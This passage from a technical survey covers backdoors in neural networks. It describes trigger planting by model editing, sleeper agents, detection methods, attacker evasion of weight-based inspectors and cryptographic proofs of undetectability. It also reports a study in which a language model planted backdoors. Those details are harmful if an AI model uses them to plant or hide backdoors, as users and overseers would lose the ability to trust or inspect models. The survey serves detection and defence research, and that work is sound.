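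The common direction is only part of the feature vector, because the surrounding text changes how a model represents the trigger. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *BadEdit* that this variation was too large for a single key to represent the trigger in every context. They therefore adapted model editing to fit several keys from a small set of examples at once, and included clean examples to protect normal behaviour.

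An edit using 15 examples planted a backdoor in about two minutes. The attack succeeded in nearly 100% of cases, had little effect on other tasks, and still worked in most cases after users trained the model further. When Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on poisoned data, 15 examples gave a success rate of 74%. Using all 67,349 available examples raised it to 99% but took 2.2 hours, and performance on an unrelated question-answering task fell by 29%.

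BadEdit shows that a trigger for many prompts need not require many more resources than a correction for one. It does not show that every such trigger is separable in the sense of the theorems, because the method doesn't depend on a single detector with a threshold. BadEdit also measures success on particular tasks, such as sentiment classification, and a trigger that works throughout one task may fail in another.

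### Language models as editors

Researchers have begun to let language models choose the edits. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra found that the small model often got stuck repeating the same lines, so it changed 0.016% of the model's weights to prevent this. The edited model solved 48.1% of the problems on MATH-500, a standard test, up from 7.9%. The edit also unintentionally tripled the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

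The edit generalised well because the errors had a common cause. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reconstructed the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It averaged the model's internal vectors over each kind and took the difference as a "loop direction" u. It then changed the weights of two layers to push the model away from this direction. The change in each layer is a rank-one matrix, ΔW = uvᵀ, which adds (v · h)u to the model's internal vector, where h contains the outputs of the layer's neurons. Four pairs were enough because looping moved the vectors in a consistent direction, so the shifts had a large part in common.

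Finding u took Astra 15 minutes, but choosing v took about eight hours of trial and error. Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with linear conditions. The weights v had to push looping tokens at least a fixed distance away from u while hardly affecting productive ones. No v separated the two groups perfectly, but a good compromise was enough. With Astra's direction, Barry's edit changed about 16,000 weights instead of 130,000 and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. With a direction found by a simple repetition detector, without any language model, it scored 47.8%.

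The repair removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the same approach hardly improved Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Takehi and colleagues also made only one attempt at each limit on how often Astra could run the model. The MATH-500 score was 14.1% with a limit of 25 runs and 48.1% with a limit of 50, so a single attempt is weak evidence of how reliable the method is.

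It is also unclear how well such editors understand the weights they change. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers but did not let it run the classifiers. The model did accurate local arithmetic but often guessed what the outputs meant from familiar datasets. Ahmed did not test editing, but notes that an editor can find a useful change by search without such understanding, which fits the long search for v.

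Skianis and Likas (2026) measured generalisation directly in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They gave four leading language models 16 examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, and asked them to write the task into the weights of a smaller model. Completed edits reached average accuracies of about 88% to 93% on new items. Many of the edits consisted of a few neurons that detected the prompt format and added a vector for the task. In a sample of working edits of this kind, the largest neurons also responded to other tasks in the same format. Their typical activation was 6.1 on their own task, 4.0 on the other tasks, and 0.00 on ordinary text.

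The format detectors also missed rewordings. When Skianis and Likas presented the task as a question and answer instead, the accuracy of one editor's edits fell to 13%, while the unedited model still reached 89% with the 16 examples in its prompt. In another experiment, they told GPT-6 Astra that they would test its edits on four wordings and showed it all four. Average accuracy across the four rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the typical edit changed 16 times as many weights. The edits did not generalize well to five wordings that Astra had not seen, where accuracy was only 21%.

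*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* reports that one of five language models planted a backdoor in all three networks tested, each time with a fixed trigger that worked across many inputs.

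## Can tests or inspection reveal a hidden trigger?

An owner who corrects an error already has the input that caused it, and can get the feature vector for the detector neuron by running the model once on that input. Someone who suspects a hidden trigger has no such input. They can check each guess with one run, but they have to find the right input among all possible inputs, or else find traces of the trigger in the weights.

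### The odds of random testing

The selectivity theorem implies that a random prompt activates a given detector neuron with probability at most 2^(−(1+n)/2), where n is the intrinsic dimension of the prompts' feature vectors. The probability that at least one of N random prompts activates it is at most N times this bound, by the union bound.

| Intrinsic dimension n | Limit for one random prompt | Limit for a million random prompts | Prompts needed for an even chance, at least |
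|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0007 | none | 724 |
| 40 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 741,000 |
| 60 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0007 | 760 million |
| 80 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 780 billion |

At an intrinsic dimension of 60, a tester who tries a million random prompts has at most a 0.0007 probability of hitting the trigger. Every two additional dimensions double the number of prompts needed for the same chance.

The higher rows are hypothetical for today's language models. Sutton and colleagues' published limits for Wikipedia text correspond to intrinsic dimensions of about 17 to 21, and confirming a dimension of 60 would take about two billion prompts. At a dimension of 20, the theorem does not rule out success after several hundred prompts, but it gives only an upper bound on the tester's chances, and the measured rates were much lower. In the earlier test of Llama 3 8B on varied texts, none of the nearly ten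 million combinations of text and detector produced a response.

The tester also has to notice when a prompt has set off the trigger. A bizarre reply to an ordinary question is easy to spot, but a planted security flaw in a page of code may escape a quick review. Guessing what kind of prompt the attacker chose, such as a misspelt question, improves the odds of finding the trigger only a little, because one misspelt version of a question rarely activates the detector for another.

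Backdoors learned from poisoned training data are easier to find than a detector neuron that responds only within 5.7 degrees of one feature vector, because approximate versions of the trigger can also activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, studied "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, was five tokens long, and the researchers tested random selections of those tokens. In a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger produced the harmful behaviour,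 and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

### Reconstructing a trigger by optimisation

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, reconstructs triggers in image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch of changed pixels that makes the classifier assign any image to that class. Getting every image labeled "cat" normally takes a large patch. If a small patch works for only one class, that class probably has a backdoor, and the patch should resemble the trigger. The search requires some clean images but no clean copy of the model.

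In tests by *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), Neural Cleanse performed well on patch triggers but missed more complex ones. This kind of search can be useless if it relies on a wrong assumption about the trigger. ODSCAN, a reconstruction method for models that locate objects in images, searches for a patch of one solid colour. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) found that it failed when the trigger was a structured pattern such as a chessboard. When the trigger's size, shape and style were unknown, ODSCAN classified every model as clean, even after 100 search steps instead of 30.

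Stealth attacks violate a more basic assumption of Neural Cleanse, which looks for one pattern that changes the model's answer to many images. The trigger of a stealth attack can be a single complete image. Neural Cleanse also searches in small steps, following the slope of the model's output towards the target class. An inactive ReLU neuron adds exactly zero to that output, so its slope is also zero and doesn't show which direction leads to the trigger.

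Triggers are harder still to reconstruct in language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that these models' vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² five-token triggers. The hidden behaviour could also be almost any text, whereas a classifier has a short list of possible target classes. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites results from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, in which optimisation recovered only about 16% of the triggers, about as many as randomly sampled sentences did. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a 2025 project, looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Its methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

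### Sampling for memorised triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues use the model's memorized training data to narrow the search for a trigger. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text. Models often respond by reproducing fine-tuning examples, and sleeper agents reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings and collects the text fragments that recur.

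The scanner then places each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs that it contains the trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with fixed triggers, all fine-tuned on poisoned data. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a hateful sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner needs neither a clean reference copy nor prior knowledge of the trigger. However, its last step used one score for repeated sentences and another for insecure code,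 so other hidden behaviours might need their own scores.

The scanner also relies on the model having memorised its poisoned training examples. A stealth edit should leave no such examples to extract, because the attacker never trains the model on text containing the trigger.

### Comparing the suspect with a fine-tuned copy

Another approach compares the suspect model with a model that has learned only the suspect's normal behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a public model they assume to be clean. They fine-tune it on several thousand ordinary prompts until its feature vectors match the suspect's at every layer. These prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look for prompts where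 the feature vectors still differ.

In the researchers' main example, a version of Qwen2.5 7B quotes the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They compared the models on 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter showed the largest difference, although those prompts expressed no obsession and did not activate the backdoor. An investigator could therefore learn the topic of the trigger without activating the backdoor.

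They used the same model to check how much free sampling reveals. Of the 512 short texts it generated without a prompt, only one, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, related to the backdoor. When they ranked the texts by the difference between the two models, this question came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. Their method was better at picking out the useful sample, but it found no new ones, and the question would not have activated the backdoor. The comparison is also unfair to Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner because it left out the scanner's sampling settings and all its later steps, and because the trigger was an attitude instead of a fixed string.

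The method gave a signal on all eight backdoored models in the study, most of which had triggers with a recognisable meaning. Two others had memorised an arbitrary string that makes them give harmful answers. For these, the comparison highlighted requests about weapons and cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it could not locate the string. The signal was much weaker when the starting model used as a reference came from another family.

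An attacker who knows the method can train the suspect model to stay close to the public model. In the Harry Potter example, the strongest such training moved the group that revealed the backdoor from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on only one backdoor. A stealth edit would avoid most of this conflict between hiding the backdoor and keeping it working, because its neuron adds practically nothing on neighbouring prompts, so the two models would barely differ on them even without this training.

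*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base using only their outputs. It looks for models that insert biased content whenever they perform a certain task, such as writing verse, with no separate trigger. The method finds the three tasks on which the two models' predictions differ most, then searches for phrases that recur in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and never appear in the base model's. In a study of 216 poisoned models, it detected the planted content across a range of settings, with few false alarms. It works because the hidden behaviour affects a whole task, which must be on the list of candidate tasks. A trigger consisting of one exact prompt would not produce such a pattern.

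### Detecting poisoned adapters from their weights

Inspecting the weights avoids having to guess inputs. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) examines LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights that people share to customise a language model. An adapter contains the difference from the base model, so the detector doesn't need a clean copy for comparison. It summarises the adapter's changes at one layer in 20 numbers that measure properties such as how strongly the changes concentrate in a single direction. A simple classifier then uses these numbers to label the adapter clean or poisoned.

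The classifier correctly labeled all 100 test adapters in each of three model families, but under narrow conditions. For each family, it first needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters with known labels. The tests used the same two triggers as those examples, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The researchers also assumed that attackers do not try to evade the detector. With 50 clean adapters per test, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 6%.

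Backdoors may be harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites another 2026 study of poisoned adapters. Its weight-based detector separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at seven billion. For image classifiers, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* tested a very fast method that uses only average weights. It detected every backdoored model of one type but failed on several other types, because not every backdoor noticeably enlarges the weights.

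### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar tried to recover the trigger itself without running the suspect model. The models learned to name capital cities correctly even if the user suggested a wrong answer. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with the user instead. Similar phrases such as "Quartz tally:" appeared in training with correct answers, so a method could not succeed just by noticing that some opening phrases were special.

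The investigator needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, and x(k) the feature vector that token k typically has at that layer of the base model. The length of ΔW·x(k) measures how strongly the change affects that token. Averaging this length over the matrices that multiply the layer's input gives the token's score, σ(k).

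High scores alone reveal little, because every fine-tune of the same base affects some tokens more than others. The scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score across pairs of clean versions. In a small comparison, this step raised the number of recovered triggers from none of three to all three. The method takes each token's highest z in the early layers and returns the best-scoring token of at least three letters.

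Khilar fixed these rules before testing them on new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the rules returned a token that was part of the trigger. A random pick from the vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens would succeed about once in 10,000 tries. The models were all versions of SmolLM2 or GPT-2 with fewer than 500 million parameters. They all learned the same artificial task, with the trigger in one of every eight training examples, so the result may not carry over to large models or rarer triggers.

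The same scores can also be used for the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the reference models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that test.

### Attackers who know what the inspector measures

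Khilar then played the attacker, using increasingly well-informed ways to hide the trigger from the method.

| Attacker's precaution | Trigger token recovered | Backdoor still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 14 | yes |
| Leave layers 0–5 untrained | 12 of 14 | yes |
| Leave layers 0–5 untrained, then train them on clean data | 10 of 12 | yes |
| Leave layers 0–12 untrained and add a clean model's changes | 0 of 8 | in 4 of 8 |
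| Leave layers 0–12 untrained and add random noise | 0 of 8 | in 8 of 8 |
| Penalise the trigger's score during training | 0 of 8 | in 8 of 8 |

The scan covers layers 0 to 8, so an attacker can move the backdoor above them and fill the lower layers with plausible changes. Copying these changes from a clean model destroyed half the backdoors, but using random noise of the same size destroyed none. Scanning more layers did not solve the problem. In one such model, a scan of only layers 14 to 18 revealed the trigger, but a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it because uninformative layers produced higher scores.

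The attacker in the last row adds the inspector's statistic to the training objective. The backdoor kept working in all eight models, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in some part of some layer, but it no longer had the highest score overall. A longer list of candidates could therefore include it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would cause.

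Combining several kinds of evidence may make evasion harder. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods on the same trained backdoors in Qwen3.5 4B, with the clean base model as the reference. The best method translated the weight differences into words, and in 11 of 12 settings its first ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour. Training the suspect model to imitate the base model on clean inputs hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or feature vectors, but barely affected the weight-based method. Reordering the neurons within layers had the opposite effect, because it scrambles a comparison of weights but leaves the model's answers unchanged, so no single method withstood both evasions.

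The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method for finding triggers ranked the trigger phrase just as high in the controls. The method detected that the model had learned to recognize the phrase, which does not prove that the phrase activates a hidden behavior.

### Using a recovered trigger to remove the backdoor

Khilar compared two uses of a recovered token. One is a weight edit that changes the early layers so that they no longer respond to the token's direction in representation space. The other is a filter that deletes the token from every prompt without changing the model. Across six backdoors, the edit reduced the average success rate from 100% to 10%, and the filter reduced it to 5%. Accuracy on clean prompts was 86% with the edit and 88% with the filter.

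The edit and the filter did equally well on four of the six backdoors. The fifth still worked 59% of the time after the edit, compared with 23% with the filter. The edit removed the sixth completely, while the filter left it working 7% of the time. The filter takes only one line of code, but it has to run wherever anyone uses the model, whereas an edit stays with the weights when someone copies them. A filter also deletes the trigger word from innocent prompts, which matters more for a common word such as "protocol" than for a rare code.

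Inspection can find a trace of the trigger without finding the weights that carry out the hidden behaviour. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models that switch to French or German after a fixed trigger. When the trigger was already known, individual components of the models' internal vectors separated prompts with and without it almost perfectly, but these components did not always control the change of language.

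### Does a detector neuron stand out?

None of these weight-reading methods was tested on a stealth edit of the kind Sutton and colleagues describe. If the defender has the original model, a one-neuron edit should be easy to find, because subtracting one set of weights from the other gives zero everywhere except at the edited neuron. An attacker could hide the edit by reordering the neurons, but the defender could then match each neuron to the identical one in the original and look for the one without a match.

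The closest measurement comes from *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026). Tanveer planted a backdoor in the language model Phi-2 by directly changing about 0.0002% of its weights, which is similar to the 0.00014% changed by replacing one neuron in GPT-J. The edited model predicted the same next token as the original at every position tested in eight ordinary prompts. However, comparing its weights with the clean model's revealed a large outlier, and a separate check for unusual structure flagged one of the two altered weight matrices.

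The results were less useful without the original model for comparison. Tanveer tested 22 models with a scanner that can work without a reference. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector, which did better on their own kind of edit but also raised false alarms.

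Sutton and colleagues' settings for a stealth edit suggest that its neuron would have unusually large weights. A response of 50 with a margin of 0.005 requires a gain of 50/0.005 = 10,000. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, normalised feature vectors have a length of about 64, so the neuron's weights would have a combined length of about 10,000/64 ≈ 156. If an ordinary neuron's weights are typically around 0.02, their combined length is about 1.3, less than a hundredth as much. This estimate is based on the formula and an assumed typical weight, not on measurements of edited models. Anyone building a practical detector would also need to know how often clean models contain neurons with equally large weights.

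An attacker could make the neuron less conspicuous, but each method has a drawback. With ReLU neurons, the attacker can cut the gain to 100 and make the outgoing weights 100 times larger, but this moves the anomaly to another matrix. The attacker can also replace the neuron with 100 neurons that each have a gain of 100, but their incoming weights would all point in the same direction, and the model would lose 100 neurons instead of one. Loosening the threshold from 0.005 to 0.05 reduces the required gain to 1,000, but it widens the region that activates the neuron from about 6 degrees around the trigger to 18, which makes accidental discovery more likely.

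A defender who singles out the neuron also learns about the trigger, because the neuron's incoming weights are roughly a scaled copy of the trigger's feature vector. The weighted sum inside the neuron therefore shows how close any trial prompt comes to the trigger, even while the model's answers remain normal.

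## When is detection provably out of reach?

Anyone who inspects the planted neuron can detect a one-neuron edit, because the neuron's weights are probably unusually large and resemble the trigger's feature vector. Cryptographers have studied backdoors that are harder to detect. For some, they prove that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is intractable. For one recent construction, they prove that the weights contain almost no evidence of the backdoor.

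### Three meanings of "undetectable"

Suppose a tester receives either a clean model or a backdoored one, with equal probability, and has to say which it is. The tester's advantage is the share of backdoored models they flag minus the share of clean models they flag. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test. A tester with an advantage of 0.1 is right 55% of the time. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage is close to zero for every tester of a stated kind:

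- Black-box undetectability covers testers who use efficient algorithms but can only submit inputs and see the answers. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key.
- White-box undetectability covers efficient algorithms that can also read every weight.
- Statistical undetectability covers any algorithm that reads the weights, even one with unlimited computing power.

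Each of these guarantees is stronger than the last. All three depend on which clean models the tester must distinguish from the backdoored ones, so a proof has little practical relevance if nobody would release such clean models.

### Backdoors that queries cannot reveal

The formal definitions of black-box and white-box undetectability come from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022). In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to change a few unimportant digits of any application so that the model approves it. This backdoor is more powerful than a stealth attack on one prompt, because the key works on every input.

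Their black-box construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature. To find even one such input without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature. Someone who has seen many backdoored inputs still can't make a new one without the key. The method works for any model and needs no training data. But the guarantee doesn't cover testers who read the weights, because the model has to contain the signature check.

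Goldwasser and colleagues studied white-box undetectability in models whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The tester may see all the weights and the training data. The proofs cover random Fourier features (a classifier built on randomly chosen cosine waves) and networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

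The result also limits what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose a training algorithm always produced classifiers without adversarial examples. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them, every input would have an adversarial example, but no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored classifier from a robust one.

### Two problems that can hide a backdoor

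The proof for ReLU networks relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). A tester receives t lists of d random numbers. In the clean case, the numbers are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In the other case, the lists vary more along one hidden direction v, where the variance is 1 + θ. This direction is sparse, with only k of its d coordinates nonzero. In a neural network, each list holds the incoming weights of one neuron.

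For example, suppose we have 10,000 lists of a million numbers, with a hidden direction that involves 100 coordinates equally and θ = 1. Someone who knows the direction can add up the right coordinates and clearly see that the variance has doubled. Someone who doesn't know it could check one coordinate at a time, but the variance of each affected coordinate rises by only 1%. The random error in measuring that variance is about 1.4%, so roughly 240,000 of the unaffected coordinates will show a rise at least as large by chance. Trying every set of 100 coordinates would reveal the signal, but there are about 10⁴⁴² such sets.

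The same reasoning shows roughly where the difficulty begins. The extra variance per coordinate is θ/k, and the largest chance fluctuation among d coordinates is of the order √(log d / t). Checking single coordinates therefore works once θ is well above

k · √(log d / t).

The hardness assumption is that no efficient algorithm works reliably when θ is far below this level and k is at most about √d. Exhaustive search succeeds at much weaker signals, so the data contain enough information, but extracting it seems impractical. Support for the assumption comes from the planted clique problem, which asks whether someone has hidden a fully connected group of points in a large random network. An efficient algorithm for sparse PCA in this range would also solve cases of that problem that researchers have long believed intractable.

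The proof for random Fourier features uses continuous learning with errors, or CLWE. In CLWE, a tester receives points and must decide whether they follow a normal distribution or bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers along one secret direction. Researchers call the layered version "Gaussian pancakes". From a slightly wrong angle, the layers overlap and look like an ordinary normal distribution, and a high-dimensional space has too many angles to try. An efficient way to tell the two cases apart would also solve lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions and underlie much of modern cryptography.

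The layers also make the backdoor work. Adding the secret key to an input shifts nearly every cosine wave in the model by about half a period. Since cos(2π(s + ½)) = −cos(2πs), nearly every feature changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer.

### Hiding a backdoor in a trained image classifier

The weights of an already trained model do not follow a known random distribution, so a proof has no obvious clean distribution to compare a backdoored model with. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) creates one by adding random noise to some of the weights in the classifier's final layers and defining the noisy model as the clean reference. The backdoored model receives the same kind of noise plus a signal along a hidden sparse direction, so telling the two models apart is a sparse PCA problem. The trigger is a faint pattern that can be added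 to any image to move its feature vector along the hidden direction.

The attack was tested on three networks: a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a larger one (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT). The experiments used three collections of small images: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
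|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

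Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 9.1 points across all nine configurations, although the paper's summary gives the range as 1.5 to 8. The attack was more reliable on CIFAR-10 than on the traffic signs, where success varied widely from run to run.

Choudhary and colleagues also ran three detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every model or none. UNICORN reached 0.5 in two of the nine configurations. With ten backdoored and ten clean models per configuration, chance can easily produce an advantage of 0.1 or 0.2, so the overall figure is close to what guessing would give. This is evidence against only these three detectors, while the theorem covers every efficient algorithm.

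### What if the defender has the original weights?

The theorem still holds in this case, because its proof assumes that the tester knows the original weights and can subtract them. The subtraction leaves pure noise for the reference model and noise with a hidden signal for the backdoored one. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart.

However, the subtraction does show that someone has changed the model. A defender who expected an exact copy can reject it without knowing whether the change was malicious, and a cryptographic hash would be enough to detect the change. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector has to accept the noisy reference because it gives practically the same answers as the original. In their tests, the two agreed on 97.2% to almost 100% of images. The argument is convincing if "clean" means "behaves correctly". But an honest distributor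 has little reason to add random noise to a few columns of weights, so a detector that flagged all such models would raise few false alarms. The guarantee matters more if the defender has no original, or if honest changes that look like noise are common.

The models in the experiments also don't meet the theorem's condition. The theorem requires θ to be far below k√(log d / t), where t is now the number of altered columns. For ResNet-18, with d = 512, k = 22 and t = 10, this is about 17, but the experiments used values of θ between roughly 9,200 and 25,600. Choudhary and colleagues note that θ/k did not rise systematically with layer size, which is compatible with a condition about growth. But three networks are too few to establish how θ/k grows, and the theorem does not rule out detection at these sizes.

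At such strengths, the hidden direction would account for about 95% or more of the squared change in ResNet-18's altered columns. A defender with the original weights could probably find it with ordinary principal component analysis, which identifies the direction of greatest variation. Even measuring accuracy would often expose the backdoor. On SVHN, ResNet-18 scored 94.3% both before the attack and with noise alone, but averaged 85.2% with the backdoor. If the theorem applied to these models, no efficient test, including measuring accuracy, could reliably distinguish the backdoor from noise alone.

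A weaker signal would fit the theorem better but might not carry the trigger through to the output. The theorem also guarantees only that a tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers grow wider. It gives no rate, so it can't be used to calculate the advantage for any particular network.

### Backdoors that no algorithm can detect

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee that holds even against unlimited computing power. In the models they study, the first layer multiplies an input x, a list of n whole numbers, by a matrix A of random numbers. The result has only m numbers, with m much smaller than n. The trainer knows a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, which A maps almost to zero. Therefore

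A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

and the model gives x and x + z almost the same output, whatever x is.

Clean matrices have such lists too, so the secret does not stand out. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of signs. After rescaling, the chance that a random list brings all m results within a small distance κ of zero is roughly κᵐ. If κ is about 2^(−n/m), this chance is about 2^(−n), so about one of the 2ⁿ lists should succeed. A backdoored matrix differs mainly in that somebody knows its near-collision. For anyone else, finding a comparable one is as hard as lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

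The theorem has one bound for concealment and one for power. The total variation distance between clean and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any tester can have, is of the order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. The strength of the backdoor compares the trainer with an efficient outsider. It is the smallest output difference the outsider can achieve between two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference between the trainer's pairs. It is at least of the order

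2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

again up to smaller factors, where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The following values leave out constants and logarithms and take β = 1.

| Input size n | First-layer outputs m | Limit on any tester's advantage | Strength of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 10²⁷ |
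| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 10²⁹⁶ |

When the strength is below 1, the theorem guarantees the trainer nothing beyond what an outsider could achieve. Stronger compression helps the trainer in both columns, but concealment improves slowly while strength grows very rapidly.

The bound on concealment is nearly the best possible, because a very simple test, summing the squared entries of A, comes close to it. The secret fixes one combination of the numbers in each row almost at zero, which lowers the sum by about m. The sum normally has a standard deviation of about √(2mn), so the drop is about √(m/(2n)) standard deviations. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is about 0.07 standard deviations, which helps a tester very little.

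An honest developer can use the same secret to prove ownership of the model. The developer reveals z, and anyone can check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. An outsider could not have efficiently computed such a z from the weights. This proof works only once, because z is then no longer secret, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that they know a secret without disclosing it. Their theorem rules out forged proofs, but it does not cover whether a thief could destroy the proof by altering the first layer.

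These results cover a narrow class of models. The first layer must stay random throughout training. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, which excludes the usual final step of reducing hundreds of features to ten classes. Inputs must be discrete, because with arbitrary real numbers anyone could calculate a change that A maps exactly to zero. The backdoor makes different inputs collide, but does not force an answer of the attacker's choice. In a system that matches images by comparing their outputs, the trainer could make a heavily altered image pass as the original, but could not choose a different image for it to match.

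Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that turns 784 pixels into 256 numbers. These dimensions match the first row of the table, where neither bound is useful. The backdoored images still collided far more closely than other pictures of the same kind of clothing. In separate tests on single random matrices with 100 columns, the planted secret came more than 100 million times closer to zero than anything three search algorithms found. The statistical guarantee no longer covers such extreme secrets. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient algorithms still could not detect them, but have not proved it.

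### What is the secret key worth?

An undetectable backdoor matters only if the key lets its owner do something others can't. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the 2022 paper never examined this condition, and that the CLWE construction doesn't meet it. An efficient algorithm without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the construction's strength is below 1. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

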